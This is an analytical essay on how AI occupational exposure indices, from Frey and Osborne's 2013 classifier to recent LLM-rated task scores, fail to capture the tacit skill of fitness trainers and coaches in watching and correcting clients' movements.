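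The skill closest to a coach's reading of an athlete is social perceptiveness, which means noticing how other people react and understanding why. Its importance for coaches is 75, the same as for reading comprehension. Social perceptiveness would cover noticing that a client is afraid of the bar, but not noticing that her knees are drifting.

The abilities include near vision, the ability to see details within a few feet, which scores 66 for coaches, and far vision, which scores 56. These ratings concern eyesight, and a novice's eyes may be better than an expert's. The archaeology student in Goodwin's film presumably saw the dirt as clearly as her professor did, but she did not know where in it to measure. Two other abilities come closer to describing a trained eye. Problem sensitivity, recognising that something is wrong or soon will be, scores 69, and flexibility of closure, finding a known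 pattern among distracting material, scores 53. Both are general abilities that mechanics and proofreaders also use, and neither rating shows whether someone can apply them to a moving body.

These workers are often close to the people they teach. In the ratings of working conditions, 86% of fitness trainers have face-to-face discussions every day and 52% work "very close (near touching)" to others. Among coaches, 27% work that close and another 47% work at arm's length. The trainers' percentages fit a sample of about 21 people (18 of 21 is 86% and 11 of 21 is 52%), so one or two different answers would change them noticeably.

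Touch is harder to find. One item covers how much time people spend using their hands to handle, control or feel things, and 38% of trainers answered "about half the time". But the item refers to objects, tools and controls, so trainers may or may not count steadying a client's hips.

A score built only from task statements uses none of these ratings. Indices built from abilities use the vision ratings, but these describe eyesight rather than skill in observing.

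Task-based scores may still capture some of this information indirectly, because people in physical jobs do different tasks. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared 21 ratings of working conditions with two exposure measures across 754 occupations. Occupations with higher exposure scores tended to have less dangerous, dirty or dull conditions. After adjustment for physical demands, wages and required preparation, the link with the task-based measure was no longer clearly different from zero. The task scores therefore already reflected much of what information about the physical side of a job would have added. Yu's ratings covered hazards, weather, repetition and freedom to make decisions, but not closeness to other people, so the comparison does not show whether this holds for work done within touching distance of a client.

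### How much experts leave out

A more detailed list would help only if someone could write it, and experts are poor at describing their own work completely. Psychologists have measured this with cognitive task analysis, a set of methods in which an interviewer takes an expert through a procedure step by step, asking what she does, what she decides and which signs she relies on.

In a 2014 study in *Academic Medicine*, Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared what the surgeons taught with a reference list of 46 steps, which they had compiled from cognitive task analysis interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 71% of the steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action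 only 13% of the time. In their own interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer began to probe.

An earlier, 2012 study by Clark and colleagues found much the same for a different emergency procedure, placing a temporary tube to keep blood flowing past a damaged artery in the thigh. Surgeons who described it from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The standard for comparison came from an interview with just one surgeon, and another surgeon then approved it.

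These samples are tiny, and emergency surgery differs from coaching. Its steps come in a fairly fixed order, so they should be easier to list than the choices of a trainer responding to a client. The reference lists also contain only what some surgeon managed to put into words, so the true omissions could be larger. But careful questioning recovered many of the missing steps, which means that much of what the surgeons left out was relational tacit knowledge, in Harry Collins's sense.

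O*NET does not question workers this way, and it could hardly do so for the many occupations it covers. It asks workers to rate task descriptions that analysts have written, mostly from published material. Trainers can write in missing tasks, but only those they know they do. If trainers forget decisions as surgeons do, few will write that they let a poor repetition pass to see whether the client would fix it herself.

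O*NET's sentences are also much coarser than the surgeons' steps. The reference list for one short operation had 46 entries, while O*NET has about 20 for a whole occupation. Many details are missing because the database was not designed to record them.

### Whether a competent rater can supply the rest

Eloundou and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They doubted that occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and warned that their approach might omit skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job". They added that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown did not represent how people do most of the work. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and objects that later studies and policy reports have used the scores without always repeating such warnings.

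Index makers can reasonably reply that a task statement only has to identify an activity, and a competent rater can supply the rest. Nobody needs a written account of balance to judge whether a robot can ride a bicycle. Similarly, a rater who reads "observe participants and inform them of corrective measures" can picture a trainer with a client and ask whether AI could do what that trainer does. On this view, an expert's inability to describe a skill doesn't matter, because the rater judges the activity and not the description.

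The reply works when the rater knows both the job and the technology, and when AI could do either all of the activity or none of it. For example, most adults understand what keeping an inventory of equipment involves, and anyone who has used stock-control software can judge how much of the work it can do. O*NET can describe this activity in a few words without losing anything.

Exposure ratings fail when the rater doesn't know both the job and what AI can do. According to Putka and colleagues, this is the normal situation, since someone who has done the job may not know what AI can do, and an AI specialist may not know the job. Averaging many raters cancels out their individual mistakes but not a gap in knowledge that they share. O*NET does ask trainers how important it is to correct clients, but the people or language models who later judge whether AI could correct clients may never have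 trained anyone.

Putka and colleagues suggest that a language model could have both kinds of knowledge. Its training data certainly includes more about coaching than most economists have read. But the model learned about the job mainly from text, which will also contain little about the parts of a skill that people rarely write down.

Some evidence suggests that language models do not fill the gap consistently. Lund and colleagues report an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who gave Eloundou and colleagues' rating instructions to three more recent models. The models' ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. A fitness trainer's job is the second kind. The models may have interpreted the jobs differently or assessed AI's abilities differently, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

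Knowing the job well does not help when one sentence combines parts with different exposure. A former trainer who knows AI well might decide that a camera can detect knees drifting inwards and a language model can phrase the cue, but neither can determine whether this client should hear it now. She has to give the sentence a single rating. Her rating will be too high for the job as a whole if she thinks mainly of the camera and the cue. If she thinks mainly of the timing, it will be too low and will hide the part that software could take over.

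Skill can also lie in the connections between tasks. Putka and colleagues point out that adding up scores for separate tasks may miss how the tasks depend on one another. O*NET lists watching clients and adapting their programmes as separate tasks, but a trainer might adapt next week's programme because he saw the client's knees drift on the eighth repetition and judged that she was tired rather than in pain. A language model can write the new programme in seconds if someone tells it this. A rater who judges the task of adapting programmes on its own will score it as highly exposed, although the model could not have written the new programme well without what the trainer saw.

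## Scores built from abilities, patents and expert judgement

Researchers built the first exposure indices before language models could rate tasks. They relied on engineers' opinions, ratings from paid online workers, patent records and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems).

These indices are still in use. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six sets of exposure estimates, including three described in this section, and averaged several to help students and career changers choose a job. They concluded that jobs in healthcare practice, a field that includes physical therapists, best combine higher pay with lower exposure. Someone could choose a training course based on such a score. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, caution that exposure measures ignore the economic, legal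 and social factors that determine whether anyone automates a task.

### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the source of the best-known figure in this field, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of the 702 occupations in their data, choosing only those they felt surest about. They read the O*NET tasks and job description for each, and asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 if a machine could do all of it and 0 if not, and 37 of the 70 got a 1.

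The question assumes that data are available, but gyms seldom record which of a coach's corrections helped. Coelli and Borland (2019) made a similar objection in *Behind the headline number*. Of the 13 nonroutine cognitive occupations that the group labelled automatable, 12 had average or higher ratings for gathering information, so people in those jobs were producing the data that the question assumed were available.

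Frey and Osborne then chose nine O*NET ratings to predict the labels. They expected three kinds of work to resist automation, which they called engineering bottlenecks:

- perception and manipulation, for which they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions;
- creative work, for which they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
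- social work, for which they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

None of the ratings Frey and Osborne use for perception and manipulation measures perception. Their paper discusses how badly robots pick out objects in a cluttered scene and how much they would gain from a sense of touch. But the dexterity ratings describe what a worker's hands can do, and the cramped-space rating describes the workplace. They left out O*NET's ratings for vision and flexibility of closure.

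The last step was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. It assumed that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of a hidden quantity, f, and turned f into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and testing it on the rest. Its average score was 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The group's labels therefore followed the nine ratings consistently, but the test could not show whether the labels were right.

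An occupation's probability is the estimated chance, based on nine ratings, that it belongs with the jobs the group thought automatable. The group had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.94. Coaches, fitness trainers, dancers, choreographers, physical therapists and sports officials were not among the 70 occupations the group labelled, so their task lists did not affect their scores. Social perceptiveness is the only rating that has much to do with perceiving another person, and it does not cover noticing faults in how someone moves.

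Probabilities from this method also cluster near 0 and 1, which Coelli and Borland attribute to the type of model and the nearly even split of the labels. A fitness trainer's probability of 0.085 is more than six times a coach's 0.013, but this does not mean the trainer faces six times the risk.

### An umpire at 0.98 and a choreographer at 0.004

Frey and Osborne gave umpires, referees and other sports officials a 0.98 probability of computerisation, the same as bank tellers, and gave choreographers 0.004, about the same as surgeons. Yet umpires and choreographers both spend much of their time watching trained people move and judging whether the movement was right.

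Since nobody labelled either occupation, the whole gap must come from the nine ratings. The paper does not print these for each occupation, but Coelli and Borland's results allow a rough reconstruction. They fitted a simpler model to the 70 labels, in which each rating has a fixed weight. They also estimated how each rating changes, on average, as the predicted probability rises. Multiplying the weight by the average change shows how far each rating would move f between a typical occupation at 0.004 and a typical one at 0.98:

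| O*NET rating | Typical change in level (scale 0 to 7) | Weight | Effect on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social perceptiveness | −1.2 | −7.9 | +9.6 |
| Originality | −1.6 | −2.0 | +3.2 |
| Persuasion | −1.2 | −2.5 | +2.9 |
| Fine arts | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Negotiation | −1.1 | +4.6 | −4.9 |
| The other four together | | | −2.0 |

The effects add up to 9.6, close to the actual difference of 9.4 in f between the two probabilities. The effect of social perceptiveness alone is large enough to account for the gap. For choreographers, fine arts probably counts for more than the table suggests, because O*NET's definition of it includes dance and most occupations score close to zero. A five-point difference on that rating would move f by about 5.

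These weights are uncertain. Coelli and Borland had only 70 cases for nine overlapping ratings, and the positive weight on negotiation, which would make jobs that need more negotiation easier to automate, suggests that the model could not properly separate the effects of the ratings. Whatever the weights, none of the nine ratings reflects how hard it is to see that a runner's foot touched the line or that a dancer's hip has lifted.

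The high score for officials may still prove partly right, since major tennis tournaments now use cameras instead of line judges. But the classifier had no information about cameras or about what officials look at. It put officials near 1 because their ratings resembled those of clerks and cashiers.

### Fifty-two abilities, none of them touch

Felten, Raj and Seamans used O*NET's 52 abilities in place of Frey and Osborne's nine ratings. In their 2018 version, they measured AI progress by the trend in published test results. For the 2021 version, the AI Occupational Exposure index or AIOE, they chose ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and strategy games, and asked online gig workers whether each was related to each ability. If x_ij is the strength of the link between application i and ability j, the exposure of the ability is the sum over the ten applications:

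A_j = Σ_i x_ij

The score for occupation k is an average over the abilities, in which each ability counts according to its level (L) and importance (I) in that occupation:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

They then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation gets zero.

The 52 abilities are cognitive, psychomotor, physical or sensory. O*NET classifies social perceptiveness as a skill, so the calculation omits it. The sensory abilities cover sight, hearing and speech but not touch, so the formula doesn't capture what a physical therapist feels in a stiff shoulder, except perhaps as hand steadiness.

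The exposure score can reflect a coach's perceptual skill only through general abilities such as near vision and problem sensitivity. These tend to raise the score because image recognition is related to seeing. Physical abilities such as stamina and trunk strength tend to lower it because none of the ten AI applications involves a body. In the published ranking, dancers have the lowest exposure, followed by fitness trainers and aerobics instructors.

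An invented example shows how much such a score can depend on the trainer's own physical effort. Suppose a trainer's job needs only stamina (exposure 0.5, weight 20), near vision (exposure 3, weight 12) and oral expression (exposure 4, weight 16). The weighted average is 110/48, or 2.3. If the trainer moves the business online and stops demonstrating exercises, the weight on stamina might fall to 5. The average would then rise by about a third, to 102.5/33, or 3.1, even though the trainer watches clients as closely as before and needs the same skill to do it.

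### A questionnaire about machine learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, scored work activities instead of workers' abilities. Online raters judged about 2,000 short descriptions of activities that O*NET uses across occupations, marking on a five-point scale how well each of 23 statements fitted the activity. The statements cover, for example, whether the goal is clear, whether feedback comes quickly, whether mistakes are tolerable, whether large sets of digital examples exist, and whether the activity needs physical dexterity. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for each occupation's suitability for machine learning.

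No statement in the rubric is about whether a worker has to perceive another person. Perception can affect the score only if a rater pictures a trainer watching a client and answers accordingly, and the shared descriptions make this less likely because they are even less specific than the task statements. But the rubric has an advantage over the other methods here because its questions are about what a machine would need in order to learn the work. The answers therefore don't depend on whether a human expert can put the skill into words.

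The rubric would give the correction sequence a mixed result. The input could be a video and the output a cue, which is a clear enough pairing. Feedback on the cue is quick, but an injury may come much later. A wrong cue does little harm in a warm-up but can do much more under a heavy bar. Large sets of digital examples are scarce.

Whether a task has large digital datasets can change quickly. Tolan and colleagues point out that this becomes a property of a task only once someone considers using AI for it. If a gym chain filmed its trainers for a year, their work would become more suitable for machine learning, even though they would be doing the same work as before.

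Massage therapists were rated the least suitable of all occupations for machine learning. Massage depends heavily on touch, which the rubric accounts for crudely through its statement about dexterity and physical skill. Frey and Osborne had given massage therapists a 0.54 probability of computerisation, and in their model manual skill did little to lower such estimates.

### Matching patents to task statements

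*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2020) compares patent titles with O*NET's task statements, without using raters. Webb searched for patents containing general AI keywords, took verb-noun pairs from their titles, such as "recognise" and "image", and looked for the same pairs in the task statements. A task scores highly if its pairs are common in AI patents, and an occupation's score combines its tasks' scores.

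Perceiving a person could be included in this calculation if inventors patented systems for it and described them in words like O*NET's. The one task statement for trainers that describes correction would yield a verb-noun pair such as "observe" and "participant". A patent for estimating a person's posture from video might yield "estimate" and "posture". These pairs do not match, even though the invention could do part of the trainer's work. Webb grouped nouns of related meaning, which resolves some mismatches but not those between verbs. The method can also produce false matches, for example between a trainer monitoring a client's progress and a system monitoring the progress of an industrial process.

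For coaches, whose O*NET tasks do not mention correcting a movement, a patent for doing exactly that would have nothing to match.

Patents are also an uneven record of what machines can do. Tolan and colleagues note that companies and industries differ in how readily they patent, and that a count of patents doesn't measure their quality. An exercise app whose makers never applied for a patent would not affect a trainer's score, however well it worked.

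### Fourteen abilities between tasks and benchmarks

Tolan and colleagues included social abilities in their calculation. They linked 59 general tasks, drawn from two worker surveys and O*NET, to 328 AI benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities. These abilities include visual processing, communication, and "mind modelling and social interaction", which means understanding and anticipating what others believe, want and intend.

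Six annotators decided which abilities each task needs. They were to mark an ability only if all instances of the task inherently require it, and two votes were enough to include it. For "instructing, training or teaching people", the votes were as follows:

| Ability | Votes out of 6 | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and expression | 6 | Yes |
| Communication | 6 | Yes |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | 5 | Yes |
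| Memory processes | 4 | Yes |
| Attention and search | 1 | No |
| Emotion and self-control | 1 | No |
| Visual processing | 0 | No |
| Sensorimotor interaction | 0 | No |

The rule about all instances explains the zeros, because people can teach by letter or telephone, without sight. Attention and search, which includes focusing on the relevant part of a stream of information, is close to the skill of spotting one fault among many moving limbs, but it got only one vote. The general task therefore leaves out what distinguishes a physical instructor from other teachers.

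Social perception does enter, through mind modelling, but then almost disappears. Tolan and colleagues measured how actively researchers were working on each ability by counting documents that mention the related benchmarks in an online archive of AI writing. They then multiplied each ability's relative weight in an occupation by this research intensity and added up the results:

score = Σ_a (w_a × r_a), where the weights w_a add up to 1

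They found almost no research intensity for mind modelling and some of the highest for visual processing. Because the weights must add up to 1, a greater need to understand people takes weight from other abilities and tends to lower the score, while a need for sight tends to raise it. Suppose a job needs four abilities equally, with invented research intensities of 0.12 for comprehension, 0.05 for memory, 0.04 for communication and 0.01 for mind modelling. Its score is 0.055. If the annotators had added visual processing, at 0.15, the score would be 0.074, about a third higher. This method therefore makes an instructor look less exposed when annotators leave out the visual processing needed to watch learners.

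The vision benchmarks also have little to do with coaching. The list includes tests of whether a program can locate a person's joints in an image, such as MPII, Human3.6M and Leeds Sports Poses. These three account for less than 0.1% of the documents combined, compared with 17% for the board game Go, whose name is also a common English word. Most of the vision research was on other subjects, such as handwritten digits and everyday objects.

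Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework probably captures visual processing, movement and navigation poorly. Annotators often chose sensorimotor interaction where they could have chosen vision, and the list of tasks lacked a category for processing unstructured sights and sounds, which its designers added later. The results also depend on how strictly annotators judged which abilities a task needs. When Tolan and colleagues raised the annotators' votes by one standard deviation, so that tasks counted as needing more abilities, sports and fitness workers moved from about a quarter of the way up the list of 119 occupations to almost the middle.

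### The scores side by side

Frey and Osborne published a score for every occupation they covered, as did Tolan and colleagues, but the scales differ. Tolan and colleagues present each score as a position between 0 for the least exposed occupation and 1 for the most, so the table converts Frey and Osborne's ranking to the same form.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Position among 702 occupations (2013) | Position among 119 groups (2021) | Group that contains it (2021) |
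|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choreographers | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.43 | Creative and performing artists |
| Coaches and scouts | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.25 | Sports and fitness workers |
| Physical therapists | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.45 | Other health professionals |
| Fitness trainers | 0.085 | 0.23 | 0.25 | Sports and fitness workers |
| Dancers | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.43 | Creative and performing artists |
| Sports officials | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.25 | Sports and fitness workers |

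The largest disagreement is over officials, and much of it comes from how occupations are grouped. Tolan and colleagues used an international classification that puts officials, coaches, fitness instructors and athletes together, so they all get the same score. The classification also separates people who do similar work. A private dance teacher is grouped with "other teaching professionals" and scores 0.60, while an aerobics instructor who corrects the same kinds of fault to music scores 0.25.

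Physical therapists' scores differ for another reason. In Frey and Osborne's model, caring for people and reading their reactions are associated with a low probability of automation. In the later index, a therapist's reading, reasoning and record-keeping count as highly exposed because many researchers were working on those abilities, and the social side of the work only partly offsets this. Frey and Osborne also tried to predict which whole jobs machines could take over, whereas Tolan and colleagues asked only which jobs AI research was likely to affect.

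The two scores for fitness trainers are close, at 0.23 and 0.25. This agreement is weak support for either score, since neither calculation includes the watching that clients pay trainers to do.

### Right for the wrong reason

A low score for trainers may still be correct if physical demands serve as a proxy for perceptual skill. One can test this by looking at occupations with high physical demands but little need to read another body, or the reverse.

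AIOE fits the objection well. Dancers mainly move their own bodies, while trainers largely watch other people's. If skill at reading bodies produced the low scores, trainers should score lower than dancers, but dancers score lower. Physical demands seem to explain both scores. An online running coach, who sees clients only on video, would lose most of the protection that physical demands provide but would need just as good an eye.

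Frey and Osborne's scores don't fit the idea that manual dexterity is a bottleneck to automation. Occupations at high risk of automation need more of it on average than those at low risk, 36 against 22 on a scale from 0 to 100. Coelli and Borland confirmed this pattern and found it puzzling. Massage therapists do physical work that requires a trained touch, but neither kept their score low, at 0.54. Coaches and choreographers score near zero because their ratings for social and creative work resemble those of managers, teachers and doctors.

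This second kind of stand-in is now out of date. In 2013, it was reasonable to expect persuasion and originality to hold machines back for a decade or two, but language models now write persuasive arguments and passable songs. If a coach's score were low because the job needs persuasion, it should have risen sharply since then. None of the nine ratings can be used to tell whether it should also have risen because machines can now spot a bad squat.

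Frey and Osborne foresaw how engineers might work around a problem of perception. They described a warehouse where robots found their way by reading bar-code stickers on the floor, so nobody had to solve the general problem of navigation. Filming squats from a fixed angle is a similar shortcut, and it would not change the nine ratings for a fitness trainer or the 52 abilities.

Steele and Cruz average several indices to reduce the uncertainty caused by the indices' different assumptions. As with averaging raters, this cannot capture anything that all the indices leave out.

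## Scores made by judging each task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that includes reading each task description, such as the sentence about watching participants and telling them what to correct, and judging whether AI could help with the task. None of the indices described so far includes this step. The four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote a rubric, a set of rules for labelling tasks. They applied it to O*NET twice, once with human raters and once with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Makers of newer indices usually compare their results with these 2023 scores.

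### Half the time at equal quality

Raters imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, common accessories such as a microphone, and OpenAI's most powerful language model, which reads and writes text. They then give the task one of four labels:

- E0, if the model cannot halve the time the task takes at equivalent quality;
- E1, if the model alone can halve it, through an interface such as ChatGPT;
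- E2, if the model alone cannot, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that could;
- E3, if the worker would save significant time by also having a system that can view, caption and create images.

Quality is equivalent if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

An E1 task counts as 1, an E0 task as 0, and an E2 or E3 task as one half, because building the extra software takes further investment. An occupation's beta score is the average of these values over its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues usually count core tasks double, but if all tasks count equally the formula is:

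β = (n₁ + δ × n₂) / n

Here n is the number of tasks, n₁ the number labelled E1, n₂ the number labelled E2 or E3, and δ the weight on tasks that need extra software, normally ½. Eloundou and colleagues also report results with δ at 0 and at 1, as lower and upper bounds. Using the human labels, the average score across occupations was 0.14 with δ at 0, 0.30 with δ at ½ and 0.46 with δ at 1.

Under this rubric, a trainer's corrections almost have to score zero. Raters must give E0 to any task that needs "a high degree of human interaction (for example, in person demonstrations)". This is a physical gate, a rule that gives a task zero exposure if it needs a body or physical presence. The rubric's imagined image system also "cannot take video media as inputs" and cannot read precise measurements from a picture. A trainer could have shown it a photograph of the client at the bottom of a squat,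 but not a video of her knees drifting as she rose.

Even without these rules, the test of halving the time suits some of a trainer's tasks better than others. A trainer who takes an hour to write a programme could finish in half an hour with a language model. But a set of eight squats takes about half a minute, however much help he has watching it. If a camera helped him notice faults he would otherwise have missed, his corrections would improve but take just as long, so the task would remain E0. A tool could save him time only by letting him look away or watch two clients at once.

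The rubric's worked examples are less strict about human contact than its general rule. Negotiating a contract involves a high degree of human interaction, but it gets E2 on the grounds that each side could write down its view and a language model could settle the dispute. A task's label therefore depends partly on whether raters can imagine another way of doing the work. For a squat lesson, a rater could imagine a client who films herself and receives written corrections.

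### A trainer's score worked by hand

The table lists labels for O*NET's 21 fitness trainer tasks, assigned by hand using the 2023 rubric. The labels are illustrative and are not the ones Eloundou and colleagues published.

| Label | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Planning routines and choosing music; planning physical education programmes; giving information on nutrition and lifestyle; advising on clothes and shoes; advising on heat treatments and hot baths | 5 |
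| E2 | Assessing a person and designing a programme; monitoring progress and adapting programmes; adjusting workouts for injuries; keeping stock of equipment; selling memberships and recording members' details; organising competitions | 6 |
| E0 | Watching participants and correcting them; offering alternatives in class; telling participants how hard to exert themselves; teaching breathing; demonstrating equipment; teaching sports; enforcing safety rules; maintaining equipment; giving first aid; running recreational activities | 10 |

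Beta gives the E2 tasks half weight, so the trainer's score is (5 + 3)/21, or 0.38. With no weight on those tasks the score is 5/21, or 0.24, and with full weight it is 11/21, or 0.52. The choice of weight can therefore more than double the score, even when the judgments about what AI can do stay the same.

If O*NET dropped the two E1 planning tasks from the list, beta would fall from 0.38 to 6/19, or 0.32. If it dropped the correction task instead, beta would rise to 8/20, or 0.40, because a task with no exposure lowers the average. A trainer who stopped writing plans and spent the whole day correcting clients would still score 0.38, since everyone in the occupation shares one list.

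Several labels are debatable. A strict rater might treat advice on food, shoes and hot baths as part of a conversation in the gym and move those three tasks from E1 to E0, which would lower beta to 0.24. A generous rater might think a language model alone could suggest class alternatives, adjust a workout for a sore shoulder, and design a programme from a trainer's notes. Rating those three tasks E1 would raise beta to 0.48. The correction task scores zero in both cases, so the whole range comes from help that clients could get from a book.

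### How the 2023 raters worked

Human raters mostly labelled shorter descriptions of activities that O*NET shares between occupations, along with some of the tasks. They usually did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cashier who cashes customers' cheques and an online merchant who emails confirmations. Eloundou and colleagues themselves labelled the activities that clearly needed a lot of physical work or manual dexterity, and contractors labelled the rest. The contractors had experience of reviewing the output of OpenAI's models but came from a narrow range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased their judgements about unfamiliar jobs.

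GPT-4 labelled every task together with its occupation. Its labels and the human labels had similar averages but often differed on individual tasks. The two agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases. But each gave that label to only about one task in seven, so labels assigned at random at that rate would have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.23. On beta, which has three possible values, the two agreed in 65.6% of cases.

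Some of the results are odd for occupations that depend on trained hands and eyes. Eloundou and colleagues note that barbers had fairly high exposure, which they attribute to not weighting tasks by importance. A barber's task list presumably resembles a trainer's, with a good deal of talk and administration around the one activity that customers pay for. Athletes are among 34 occupations that had no exposed tasks on any of their measures. Coaches work on the same movements as athletes but, unlike them, also do paperwork that a language model can do.

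### Seven models, retrieved evidence and a bottleneck rule

GPT-4 gave its labels without citing evidence, and the rubric describes the technology of early 2023. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built an index at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to address both problems. They had seven openly available language models label 18,796 task-occupation pairs under an updated rubric. The updated rubric describes an AI system that can browse the web, work in office software and carry out multi-step plans, and its E3 label now covers video.

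Mouchel and colleagues gave the models three aids with each task. The first was up to five passages retrieved for the task from a collection of news articles and research abstracts. The second was six O*NET ratings of working conditions: how often workers talk face to face, how responsible they are for other people's safety, how automated the job is, how important exactness is, how repetitive the work is, and how often they write letters and memos. The third was an instruction to split the task into two to five subtasks, label each one, and give the whole task the label of whichever subtasks take up most of the time. Under this bottleneck rule, a quick component that AI can speed up, such as typing a note after a physical examination, does not determine the label for the examination.

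The rule is also hard to apply to O*NET's sentence about correcting clients, which combines parts that differ in exposure. A model that follows the rule has to separate watching the set, choosing a fault, giving the cue and watching the next attempt, then weigh them by time. But time is a poor guide to their importance here. Watching fills nearly all of the half-minute, while choosing whether to speak may take a fraction of a second. If a camera could do the watching, the whole task would count as exposed, even if no machine could make the choice.

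Mouchel and colleagues then averaged the task scores, weighting each by the task's estimated share of the working day. This is better than counting all tasks equally, but the estimates come from O*NET's frequency ratings, which cannot show how often a trainer corrects clients within an hour.

To calibrate a version of the new index, Mouchel and colleagues weighted the seven models so that their combined ratings matched records of what people use Anthropic's model Claude for as closely as possible. The model with the lowest ratings received about half of the weight. The average occupation scored 0.25 in this version, compared with 0.35 in the 2023 index. General paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Scores rose for occupations that deal mainly with documents, such as market research analysts (0.50 to 0.89) and paralegals (0.53 to 0.86).

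### Better measurement or a stricter rule about presence

The lower scores could mean that the models judged the work more accurately, or only that they had stricter instructions about work done in person. The updated rubric covers such work in more detail. A task gets E0 if more than half of the work is physical or depends on personal contact that software cannot replace. The examples include in-person demonstrations and "real time interpersonal dynamics such as speeches or instruction giving". A trainer's correction is instruction given in real time, so the rubric largely determines the label before a model considers any evidence about cameras. But the rubric also allows E3 where video analysis removes the main obstacle, and a model could reasonably choose that instead.

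Published examples suggest that the models tended to choose E0 for such work. The label changed from E1 to E0 for phlebotomists explaining to patients how they will take blood, and from E2 to E0 for chiropractors advising patients on treatment. One model labelled a neuropsychologist's counselling of patients and families E0 because it needed real-time interaction in person. The passages retrieved for that task were irrelevant ones about careers counselling, so the model based the label on its own view.

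Mouchel and colleagues offer a test that does not depend on Claude. Another research team had used GPT-5 to sort O*NET tasks into physical and non-physical ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four versions of the new index scored between 0.87 and 0.92 at separating the two groups, compared with 0.82 for the 2023 labels. The new scores therefore track physical work more closely, but this does not show that they are right about what AI can do with it, because an index that gave zero to every physical task would get a perfect result.

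Without the passages, the O*NET ratings and the instruction to split tasks, the seven models were no stricter than GPT-4 had been in the 2023 index. Their average score was 0.47 for all tasks, against GPT-4's 0.35, and 0.13 for physical tasks, against 0.12. With the three aids, their averages fell to 0.31 for all tasks and 0.06 for physical ones. Both versions used the updated rubric, so its wording about presence cannot explain the fall on its own.

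Mouchel and colleagues added and removed the three aids together, so we can't tell which one lowered the scores. If the retrieved passages did, the models were responding to evidence, but if the bottleneck rule or the ratings of face-to-face work did, they were following instructions. The first explanation is doubtful for physical instructors because of how the passages were collected. The news comes from 47 outlets, many of them devoted to business and technology. The abstracts come from searches that required a word about work, such as "jobs" or "employment", so a computer science paper on judging squats from video would be included only if it happened to mention the labour market.

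The drop in the paediatricians' score from 0.48 to 0.05 was probably in the right direction but too large. Much of the 0.48 could have come from the half credit that the 2023 index gave for software nobody had built. GPT-4 put 41% of all tasks in the E2 and E3 classes, while the seven models put only 12% to 24% there. But paediatricians also write up histories and findings, and 0.05 leaves little room for AI to help with that writing. Mouchel and colleagues report a similar case, in which the calibrated index gives 0.20 to critical care nurses' documentation of patients' histories, although people use Claude for it. They point out that someone can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

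Better evidence is a less likely explanation for the low score of court reporters, because software is good at turning speech into a written record. Courts may want a person in the room who can vouch for the record, so exposure might not lead to substitution, but AI could still speed up the work. For trainers, a low score reached in the same way would reflect their face-to-face work with clients, which O*NET's ratings of working conditions already show.

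How strict the new index looks also depends on δ, the weight on tasks that need extra software. Counting workers in occupations that score above 0.5 gives the following:

| Weight on tasks that need extra software | 2023 index, millions of US workers | Calibrated MIT index, millions of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The newer index counts more workers as exposed than the older one when such software gets no credit, and fewer when it gets half or full credit. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no evidence can settle how much credit is right. The choice matters for instructors because any product that watches people move would be extra software, entering their scores through δ.

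### The same rubric with other models

Averaging scores from seven models hides how much the models differ. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement between models on a task's label was as low as 57%.

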